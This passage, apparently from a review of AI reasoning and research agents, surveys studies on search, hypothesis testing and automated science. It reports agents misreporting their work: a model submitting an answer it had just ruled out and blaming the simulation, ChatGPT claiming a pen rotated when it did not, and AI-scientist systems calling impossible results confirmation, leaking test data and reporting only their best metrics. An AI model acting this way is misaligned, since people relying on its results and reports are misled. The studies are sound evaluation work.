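Longer answers can also be less accurate on hard problems. When Wang and colleagues took 16 answers by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to each AIME problem and kept the shortest, accuracy was 77.5 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for an average answer and 68.9 per cent for a majority vote. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this, since each comparison was between answers to the same problem. But the result doesn't show that writing more caused the mistakes, because a model that has already made a mistake may keep writing as it tries to recover.

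*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found overthinking and underthinking in the same family of small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so a single limit on length would not correct both faults. In some cases a model did better with a short, direct solution but wrote a long one by default. In others it stopped when it needed more checking. Making a model begin its answer with "To" or "Let" could change the length, structure and accuracy of its working on the same question. The models' choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem.

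Reasoning models may be able to recognise a good place to stop. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that when models explore more possible continuations as they write, they find short, accurate chains of reasoning with high confidence and end them appropriately. This suggests that the usual way of generating text hides some of this ability.

### Judging a position and choosing the next move

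For *FINEREASON* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues tested two of the skills that search requires. They mapped the possible states of Sudoku, graph colouring, the 24 game and logic grid puzzles, then sampled 500 states from each type of puzzle for each test. In the first test, the model had to say whether a partly finished puzzle could still be solved. In the second, the researchers told the model the answer and asked for the next move. The model had to take a new step towards a solution if the puzzle could still be solved, and undo the last step if not.

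| Puzzle | o1: judging / moving (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: judging / moving (%) | GPT-4o: judging / moving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0 / 70.2 | 69.2 / 48.8 | 52.4 / 38.8 |
| Graph colouring | 94.6 / 65.0 | 92.6 / 46.4 | 56.4 / 49.4 |
| 24 game | 97.4 / 86.6 | 96.0 / 48.6 | 82.6 / 23.0 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 88.8 / 77.6 | 89.0 / 51.4 | 52.4 / 10.0 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the judging test, so GPT-4o could hardly tell whether most of the puzzles were still solvable. It recognised only 6.4 per cent of the unsolvable Sudoku positions. The two reasoning models judged positions much better, but Gemini still chose the wrong move about half the time. In Sudoku, most models were better at going forward than at going back, and their most common mistake was failing to return to the previous state.

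The marking was stricter than a real search would require. A model that undid its last step and immediately tried something else got no credit, because it had made two moves. A model that went back two steps also got no credit, though this can save time if the previous state was hopeless too. Some of these errors therefore reflect a failure to follow the instructions more than an inability to search. Even so, o1 solved none of the complete Sudoku puzzles. Its accuracy of about 70 per cent on single moves is far too low for a puzzle that takes dozens of them.

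### Knowing the better action and not taking it

Gemini's results suggest that a model can correctly identify its position and still make the wrong move. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game in which each of several buttons gives a different average reward. The player has 50 presses to divide between exploring, to find out which buttons give high rewards, and pressing the best one found so far. With ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried only about 65 per cent of them on average. It settled early on whichever had given the highest reward, which the researchers call greedy behaviour.

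They then asked the model to use UCB, a standard strategy that scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. The player presses the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written calculations, but in those cases it still chose the greedy button 58 per cent of the time and the right one only 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64 per cent.) When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information but didn't gather it on its own.

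Greedy play is sometimes reasonable. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB did, because there was little time to benefit from exploring. But a model still makes a mistake when it works out which button its instructions call for and then presses another. These were fairly small models from 2024, and training them on the game's rewards made them explore more.

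Newer coding agents show a related pattern. *CodeTracer* (2026) compared the steps agents took on tasks they solved and tasks they didn't. The share of steps that achieved nothing was 22 per cent on solved tasks and 40 per cent on unsolved ones, while the share that correctly changed the code was 30 per cent on solved tasks and 21 per cent on unsolved ones. The share of useful exploration was only slightly lower on unsolved tasks. The agents still found relevant information when they failed, but they often didn't use it to make the right change.

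### Search with tools

An agent can keep a list of failed attempts instead of remembering them all, or write a program that does the whole search. A program could make all 3,888 attempts at the 24 game almost instantly. The models in *FINEREASON* tended to write programs until the researchers told them not to.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested 12 models on 329 problems, such as colouring a graph or scheduling groups of golfers. For each problem, the model had to find an arrangement that met every condition or correctly say that none existed. When given tools, it could run Python and general-purpose solvers for up to eight rounds.

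| Model | Solved without tools (%) | Solved with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |

Without tools, the models often said correctly that an arrangement existed but gave one that broke a condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about whether an arrangement existed on 72 per cent of the problems but fully solved only 18.5 per cent. It ran without extended thinking, so some of its large gain came from using code for work it might otherwise have done in writing. The researchers kept only problems that at least one frontier model had failed, so scores would probably be higher on problems not filtered this way.

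Models still needed process control when they had tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used all eight rounds without submitting an answer in 180 of its 329 attempts, and only 19 of those had a correct answer in the final message. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded attempts off after four rounds, some models' scores fell by up to 37 percentage points. The models weren't told about either limit and might have worked faster if they had been. *Codoku* (2026) found a similar difficulty with programming puzzles, where agents used tools heavily to search for candidates but had trouble turning those calls into valid solutions.

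Other tests show how much of the benefit comes from accurate record-keeping. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to work out the next term of a hidden logical formula from examples, given all the earlier terms. With 255 earlier terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once in 100 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. When the models could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50, and four of the seven failures were server errors. The task has no branches to choose between, so it tests whether a model can carry out a long calculation but not whether it can decide where to search.

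Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve one step with code, then turned code execution off for the next step. The models could still see the program that had worked and had three chances to revise their answer, but their accuracy stayed below 1 per cent because they could not run the program.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that such failures come from the design of language models and that training won't remove them. The 12 models they tested solved 17 to 42 per cent of puzzles about rearranging items by written reasoning, and 76 to 94 per cent with tools. Accuracy without tools fell below half at between 19 and 31 steps, and training on the shortest solutions added less than three percentage points. These results are good evidence for using tools on these puzzles, but not for a general limit of about 30 steps, since GPT-5 has written a valid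 plan of 1,729 steps without tools.

A search program can only try possibilities that the model has described to it. *MathConstraint* states every condition exactly, so a capable agent can pass the search to a solver. Nobody could give Mara a complete list of reasons the October total might be wrong, so she had to think of the likely ones before she could check any.

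## Testing hypotheses against evidence

A chemist has a colourless solution of an unknown salt and wants to find out which metal it contains. She proposes three candidates, silver, lead and barium, and thinks silver is the most likely. She looks for a test that would not give the same result for all three. If she adds hydrochloric acid, silver and lead should each form a white solid, while barium should stay dissolved. She adds the acid and a white solid forms, so the metal isn't barium.

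She expected this result from silver, but lead would have given the same one. To tell them apart, she heats the mixture, because lead chloride dissolves in hot water and silver chloride does not. If the metal is silver, the solid should remain. It disappears, so she rejects silver in favor of lead. She then adds potassium iodide to a fresh sample. Lead should give a bright yellow solid, and it does, so two independent tests support her answer.

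This cycle of proposing, choosing a test, predicting, observing and revising can fail at any step. The chemist might have settled on silver as soon as the white solid formed. She might have added more acid, which couldn't have distinguished silver from lead, or watched the solid dissolve and still answered silver.

A solver can calculate in advance how much a test should help. Entropy measures how uncertain the solver is:

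$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. The unit is the bit, and two equally likely candidates give an entropy of one bit. The expected gain from a test is the present entropy minus the average entropy that will remain afterwards:

$$G = H_{\text{now}} - \sum_y P(y)\, H_y$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of result $y$, and $H_y$ is the entropy that would remain after that result. If the chemist thought all three metals equally likely, she would start with 1.58 bits. The acid has a one-in-three chance of leaving only barium, which means zero bits, and a two-in-three chance of leaving silver and lead, which means one bit. Its expected gain is therefore 1.58 − ⅔, or about 0.92 bits. If silver and lead remained, heating would gain the last bit, and adding more acid would gain nothing.

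### Agents as laboratory scientists

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined whether agents work like this chemist. Their study, from April 2026, covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains:

| Kind of work | Domains |
|---|---|
| Following a workflow | Simulating molecules; building model surfaces for catalysis; predicting properties of materials with machine learning; operating an atomic force microscope |
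| Planning a strategy | Working out how to synthesise a molecule |
| Testing hypotheses | Identifying metals in an unknown solution; working out a molecule's structure from spectra; inferring the layout of a hidden electrical circuit |

Given an unknown solution, the agent can look up the possible metals and their typical colours, add reagents, heat and filter the mixture, measure its acidity and perform flame tests. A program uses thermodynamic data to calculate what the agent would see. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less for later ones.

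The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each was run in two simple scaffolds: ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning, and one that used the model's built-in format for calling tools. An agent could call its model between 20 and 40 times per task and carried nothing over from one task to the next.

The agents did much better at some workflows than at testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built every surface correctly, but with ReAct it identified the metals in 60 per cent of solutions with three to five candidates and in only 28 per cent with 15 or more. GPT-4o did not exceed 6 per cent at any level.

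To see how the agents worked, the researchers turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first marked the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and commitments to an answer in the messages. It then linked them, for example by connecting a hypothesis to a test of it, the test to its result, and an old hypothesis to its revision.

In the chemist's graph, her silver hypothesis would link to the heating test, the test to the vanished solid, and the vanished solid back to the hypothesis as a contradiction. Another link would show her changing the hypothesis from silver to lead. The researchers would count silver as an untested claim if she had never tested it, since it would have no link to a test, and they would count the vanished solid as unused evidence if she had ignored it, since no link would go from it to a hypothesis.

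The table shows the percentage of traces containing each pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis stated but never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

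In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved 20 possible structures for an unknown molecule, including the correct one, and then guessed other structures one at a time without using the list. In another, it simulated its proposed structure and found that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, while the real measurement showed three. It wrote that this ruled out the structure, then submitted the structure anyway and blamed the simulation for the difference.

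Science News describes a less formal example. A YouTuber held a pen level with both hands, and ChatGPT predicted that one end would swing down if he let go of it. He let go of that end and easily kept the pen level with his other hand, but ChatGPT told him that the pen had rotated as expected.

Agents left evidence unused most often in workflow tasks, in 82 per cent of traces, compared with 66 per cent when planning a synthesis and 60 per cent when testing hypotheses. They made untested claims in 63 per cent of hypothesis-testing traces. In every type of task, they ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 10 per cent of traces or fewer, although such tests are especially useful when the solution is unknown. These patterns held on harder versions of a task. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents worked in much the same way whatever the task required.

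### What the graphs can miss

The figure of 68 per cent is easy to misread because it includes every trace with even one unused result. An agent that used 95 per cent of its results would still leave at least one unused in about 68 per cent of traces with 22 results (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68). GPT-OSS-120B made fewer tool calls than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may be partly why it appears to have used evidence best.

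The labelling rules also made evidence look unused. Every tool result counted as evidence, even a list of files, and such routine results are probably most common in workflow tasks, where the rate was highest. The rules allowed a link from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but not to a test. A result that led the agent straight to its next test therefore counted as unused unless the agent wrote down an interpretation first. The labelling model also had to leave out any uncertain link, which made more evidence count as unused.

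In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file. The researchers present this as a belief it never revised, but the model's later script used a file inside the folder, so it had evidently corrected the mistake without writing that it had.

Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the labels and links in the graphs were right, but weaker evidence that the labelling model found all the links. Some of the rates in the paper are also inconsistent. A table in the appendix gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of revision after refutation as 41 per cent, but the accompanying text gives it as 4 per cent.

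The 26 per cent includes traces in which nothing refuted the first hypothesis, so it doesn't show how often agents revised a refuted one. It is more informative to compare how often they revised after a refutation with how often they left a contradiction unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation in 41 per cent of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent, while the figures for GPT-4o were 21 and 24 per cent. These results show frequent failures to revise, but not a general refusal. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim to Science News, saying that AI refuses to change its hypothesis even when the evidence against it is clear.

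Even with these allowances, the agents sometimes made serious mistakes in handling evidence, as in the two molecule traces. The researchers analysed the patterns without regard to whether the agents' answers were right, so the effect of these mistakes on accuracy is unknown.

### How much ability explains

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much of the agents' success came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions for each domain, some testing knowledge and between 20 and 29 testing reasoning. From the answers, the researchers estimated each model's ability using

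$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

The researchers then used these estimates, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict success on whole tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

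This evidence suggests that ability mattered greatly. The researchers also report that stronger models found more relevant knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but their graphs had much the same structure as those of weaker models. If so, models can get better at scientific tasks without becoming more methodical. The revision rates only partly fit this account, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o and about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B.

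The 41.4 per cent figure also doesn't separate ability from method. With only three models, the ability scores mostly indicate which model was running, so they also reflect any difference in how the models organise their work. Some of the reasoning questions tested method too. One described a search that had returned nothing and asked whether the agent should try a different query, repeat the same one or give up.

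Results from one domain suggest that something besides measured ability affected performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 14 of 20 reasoning questions about unknown solutions correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 12. Their scores on the 20 knowledge questions were also 14 and 12. Yet on whole tasks with the easiest solutions, Claude succeeded about 58 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 16 per cent. A difference in method would produce this pattern. But a small difference in ability could too, because 20 questions measure ability only roughly and small differences in accuracy add up over a long task.

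The small share for the scaffold hides a large effect on one model. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, built-in calls | GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct | GPT-OSS-120B, built-in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a surface | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Predicting properties with machine learning | 73 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Planning a synthesis, easiest level | 85 | 88 | 5 | 78 |
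| Identifying metals, easiest level | 60 | 56 | 16 | 16 |

GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed output in 41 per cent of its traces, and a common error was leaving out tags that ReAct requires. The statistical analysis assumed that a scaffold has the same effect on every model, so it could not capture this model's trouble with ReAct's format. The graphs came only from ReAct traces, so they can't show whether agents handled evidence the same way in both scaffolds. In a separate set of traces that experts labelled by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated a plan 240 times with ReAct and 34 times with built-in calls, so the scaffold changed at least what the model wrote.

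A scaffold can fix a format without improving method, and the choice of scaffold made no difference to GPT-OSS-120B on unknown solutions. But that comparison covered only two simple scaffolds, so it provides little evidence about one designed around hypotheses, such as the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol.

### Starting from part of an earlier run

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a good start would help. They copied part of an earlier run, including the reasoning and tool results, into the agent's history and let the agent continue from there. The earlier run had either succeeded or failed, and the copied part was either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two.

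In the machine-learning tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. In the tasks on unknown solutions, spectra and synthesis, the rate rose only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run. When it received nearly all of a failed run, its success rate on solutions and spectra fell sharply, to 12 per cent or less.

The researchers take these results as evidence that better context cannot repair the agents' reasoning. But the first steps with an unknown solution may only involve looking up the possible metals, which an agent would probably do anyway, and a nearly complete run may contain all the evidence and most of the argument. The effect of the failed runs is more informative because it suggests that agents continued an argument that was going wrong instead of questioning it. In some of those runs, though, the agent may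 have had too little of the sample left to recover.

Giving agents only the experimental results, without the earlier agent's reasoning, would be more informative. If they then found the answer, their weakness would be mainly in choosing tests, and if they still failed, it would be in interpreting the results.

The study also barely covers dedicated reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B writes extended reasoning, but its formatting errors make its results hard to interpret. Science News noted that agents built on reasoning models had not yet been tested on the benchmark.

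### Choosing the next experiment

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) isolated how models choose tests and included newer models. Each of its 200 benchmark problems is a simulated chemical reaction in which a catalyst turns one substance, the substrate, into a product. The agent receives a list of 20 possible mechanisms. In each of five rounds, it chooses the starting amounts of substrate, catalyst and product. A program then runs the experiment, adds measurement noise, and reports how well each mechanism fits all the results so far.

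An agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits best after the fifth round. Because the program does the fitting, the score depends on whether the agent chose informative experiments and not on what it concluded from them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 61 per cent of the reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 57.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 on 52 per cent. A set of five experiments, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of conditions, succeeded on 46.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as this fixed set and the other five models did worse, so most models gained nothing by adapting their experiments to the results. A program that chose each experiment by an approximate calculation of its expected gain did better than any of the models.

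To find out where the models differed, Kuroki and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 score 1,200 traces, 120 from each of the ten agents. Neither judge's scores counted for its own traces. The judges gave 0, 1 or 2 for each of four steps:

- updating beliefs, or listing the mechanisms that the latest results support;
- telling hypotheses apart, or naming a specific difference between the leading mechanisms;
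- designing an experiment that directly tests this difference;
- predicting what each mechanism would make the agent observe.

All the models scored well on updating beliefs, an easy task here because the program reports which mechanisms fit best. Most could also tell the hypotheses apart, though GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were worse at it. Scores for design and prediction varied much more.

Two traces about the same reaction illustrate the difference. Both models narrowed the list to nearly the same few mechanisms. In one, a second substrate molecule has to attach to the catalyst, while in two others the catalyst only has to become active. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed using very little substrate and plenty of catalyst, and predicted that the reaction would stall under the first mechanism but continue under the others.

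Mistral Large 3 correctly identified that the two leading mechanisms differed in whether the catalyst's activation was reversible. But it proposed adding some product at the start, which does not test that difference directly, and it did not describe what the measurements would look like under each mechanism.

Models with higher planning scores tended to be more accurate. Across the ten models, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.92 for design and 0.74 for prediction. However, ten models is a small sample, and a stronger model is likely to write better explanations and choose better experiments even if writing better explanations does not lead to choosing better experiments.

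The score for design predicts success better than the score for prediction, but it is less reliable. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the traces. For prediction, their average scores for the models correlated with the judges' at 0.86 and 0.92. For design, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the 0.58 is uncertain enough that the true correlation could be zero.

Two further experiments cast doubt on whether the written planning caused the success. Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to carry out the four steps explicitly. Prediction scores rose for all nine. Accuracy fell for seven and rose for two, but every change in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Writing better predictions therefore did not clearly lead to better experiments.

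In the other experiment, the researchers gave the models only the labels M1 to M20 and how well each mechanism fitted, without descriptions of the mechanisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 44 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed, from 61 to 60.5 per cent. Without the descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have aimed its experiments at known differences between the labelled mechanisms. It must have relied on general knowledge of reactions and on the reported fits, and it may have done so to some extent in the main test too.

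### Confirmation bias in rule discovery

A solver may also choose poor tests by trying only cases that fit its favourite hypothesis. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple followed the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "each number is two more than the last" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. A triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 10, would also get a "yes" and show that the guess is too narrow.

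Six of Wason's 29 participants gave the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this task to language models, with 16 different rules and 80 games per model. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule and proposed a triple, and a program told it whether the triple followed the hidden rule. A model succeeded if any of its guesses was right. The researchers measured confirmation bias with Wason's ratio:

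$$R = \frac{\text{tests that break the current guess}}{\text{tests that fit the current guess}}$$

A lower ratio means more bias. With plain instructions, success ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But the same pattern did not appear when the researchers switched extended reasoning on in the three Qwen3 models:

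| Model | Success without reasoning (%) | Success with reasoning (%) | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 34 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 41 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three models found more rules with extended reasoning, even though a smaller share of their tests could disprove their guesses. For Qwen3-32B, that share fell from one test in three to about one in eight. Extended reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

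A test that fits the current guess can still refute it, so such a test isn't always biased. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but keep Wason's ratio because their hidden rules are generally broad. As with the unknown salt, though, a test is useful when rival hypotheses predict different results, and the ratio does not measure that.

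The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With Think-in-Opposites, the solver picks a property of its last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. With Dual-Goal, the solver looks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, and the neutral labels "DAX" and "MED" replace "yes" and "no".

With these prompts, average success rose from 42 per cent to about 56 per cent for the six models with extended reasoning. For the five without it, the average rose only from 19 to 25 per cent with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13 per cent with Dual-Goal. The prompts gave no information about the hidden rules, so the reasoning models could already explore better than they did unprompted. Less confirmation bias doesn't explain every gain, since QwQ-32B rose from 50 to 59 per cent with Think-in-Opposites while its ratio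 stayed almost the same.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on the tests the models had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites prompt. With the prompt removed, the trained models did better on new rules and on the Blicket test, in which the solver places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on.

Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. The researchers told the models when an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. Under these conditions, Qwen3-8B solved 33 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems before the training and 60 per cent after it. Qwen3-32B went from 73 to 80 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Both comparisons were with the same models before this training, so they don't show that practice with opposites caused the improvement. A model trained on the same number of its ordinary tests would make a better comparison.

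## Method in long, open-ended research

Suppose the shop's owner asks Mara whether staying open all night is worth the cost. Nobody has said what would count as an answer, so she first has to make the question specific, for example by asking whether the shop makes more profit than it would if it closed at midnight. Then she needs a baseline. The takings after midnight overstate the benefit, because some of those customers would otherwise have come the next morning, so she has the shop close at midnight for two weeks and compares the profit with that of the previous two weeks. If the council dug up the road outside during the trial, the comparison is invalid, and she has to notice this herself because the accounts won't show it. If, after three months, the figures still vary too much to show a difference, she has to decide whether to continue, try another approach or give up.

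Whoever sets a short task has usually made these decisions already. The tasks with unknown salts and hidden number rules came with a question, a set of permitted tests and a correct answer. In a research project the solver has to supply most of that, and one bad decision can waste weeks of competent work.

### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes attempts to take four machine learning ideas from an outline to a finished paper. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from generating ideas to outlining the paper, and the coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three of the attempts failed.

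In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95 per cent below the published figures, which made any comparison meaningless. In another, the plan was to use an elaborate search-based planner, but training kept timing out, so the agent replaced it with a basic standard method and never tested the idea. The agents also described impossible results, such as an error of exactly zero, as confirming the hypothesis.

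The fourth idea was a way to detect attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The detector would collect several answers to the same request and measure how much their meaning varied, on the theory that a malicious request would produce inconsistent answers. It didn't work, so the system studied why instead. It found that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, which made malicious requests look harmless. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions.

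Changing the question was good method, but some of the credit belongs to Trehan and Chopra, who selected the ideas, adjusted the prompts along the way and toned down the paper's claims. This project was also the only one without model training, so its mistakes were easier to repair. Four attempts without a controlled comparison can show what goes wrong but not how often, or why.

### Faults that a finished paper hides

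Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for particular faults on purpose. They tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that take a research direction and produce a paper, and designed experiments to isolate four faults:

- choosing benchmarks that make high scores easy and ignoring harder or more representative ones;
- data leakage, such as using the test data during training;
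- reporting whichever measure makes the results look best;
- trying several methods and reporting only those that did best on the test.

Isolating the faults matters because an easy benchmark may sometimes be the right one for the question. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh reported evidence that the systems chose benchmarks badly and looked at test data. A model that has trained on the test questions may only have memorised them, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

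The researchers also tested how easily a reader could detect such faults by giving a judge model either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code. The published rates imply that about half of the examples contained each fault, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

| Fault | Judge correct, paper alone (%) | Judge correct, with logs and code (%) | False alarms, with logs and code (%) |
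|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5 | 72.5 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 | 22 |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0 | 73.5 | 29 |
| Reporting only the best methods | 53.5 | 70.0 | 27 |

The judge did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. An expert might do better, but couldn't see what the author left out of the paper. The judge did much better with the logs and code, although it still wrongly flagged many sound examples.

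### Six days on an unpublished question

The most thorough trial, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents far more time and money. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data that no longer resemble the data it was set up for.

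For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature thoroughly enough to impress the authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. They handled disappointing first results less well. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen,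 who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had only listed approaches that failed, whereas Trehan and Chopra's system, which also turned a failed method into a paper about the failure, had found out why the method failed.

Unlike Tom, the agents also had plenty of warning that their approach was failing. A separate reviewing agent read their drafts through fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

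Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found real data, a clear improvement, but it ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution.

The trial covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they read the logs. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. The trial shows how far the agents were from a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a researcher given the same time, because nobody asked a person to answer either question in six days.

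Later studies found similar faults in other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original authors had proposed. The agents checked their work too leniently, backtracked too little and reduced the scope of the task without being asked. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) set 56 research tasks in physics, and the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts (27 per cent).

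### Where agents succeed

The evidence of success is just as strong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, estimated time horizons for public models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

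The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

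Results from everyday research work are lower but have also risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times as great when extrapolated from benchmarks as it is in OpenAI's data.

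People had already made many of the decisions about method in these tasks. An earlier OpenAI post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), described the company's "research intern" as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction, with people still judging which ideas and results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning.

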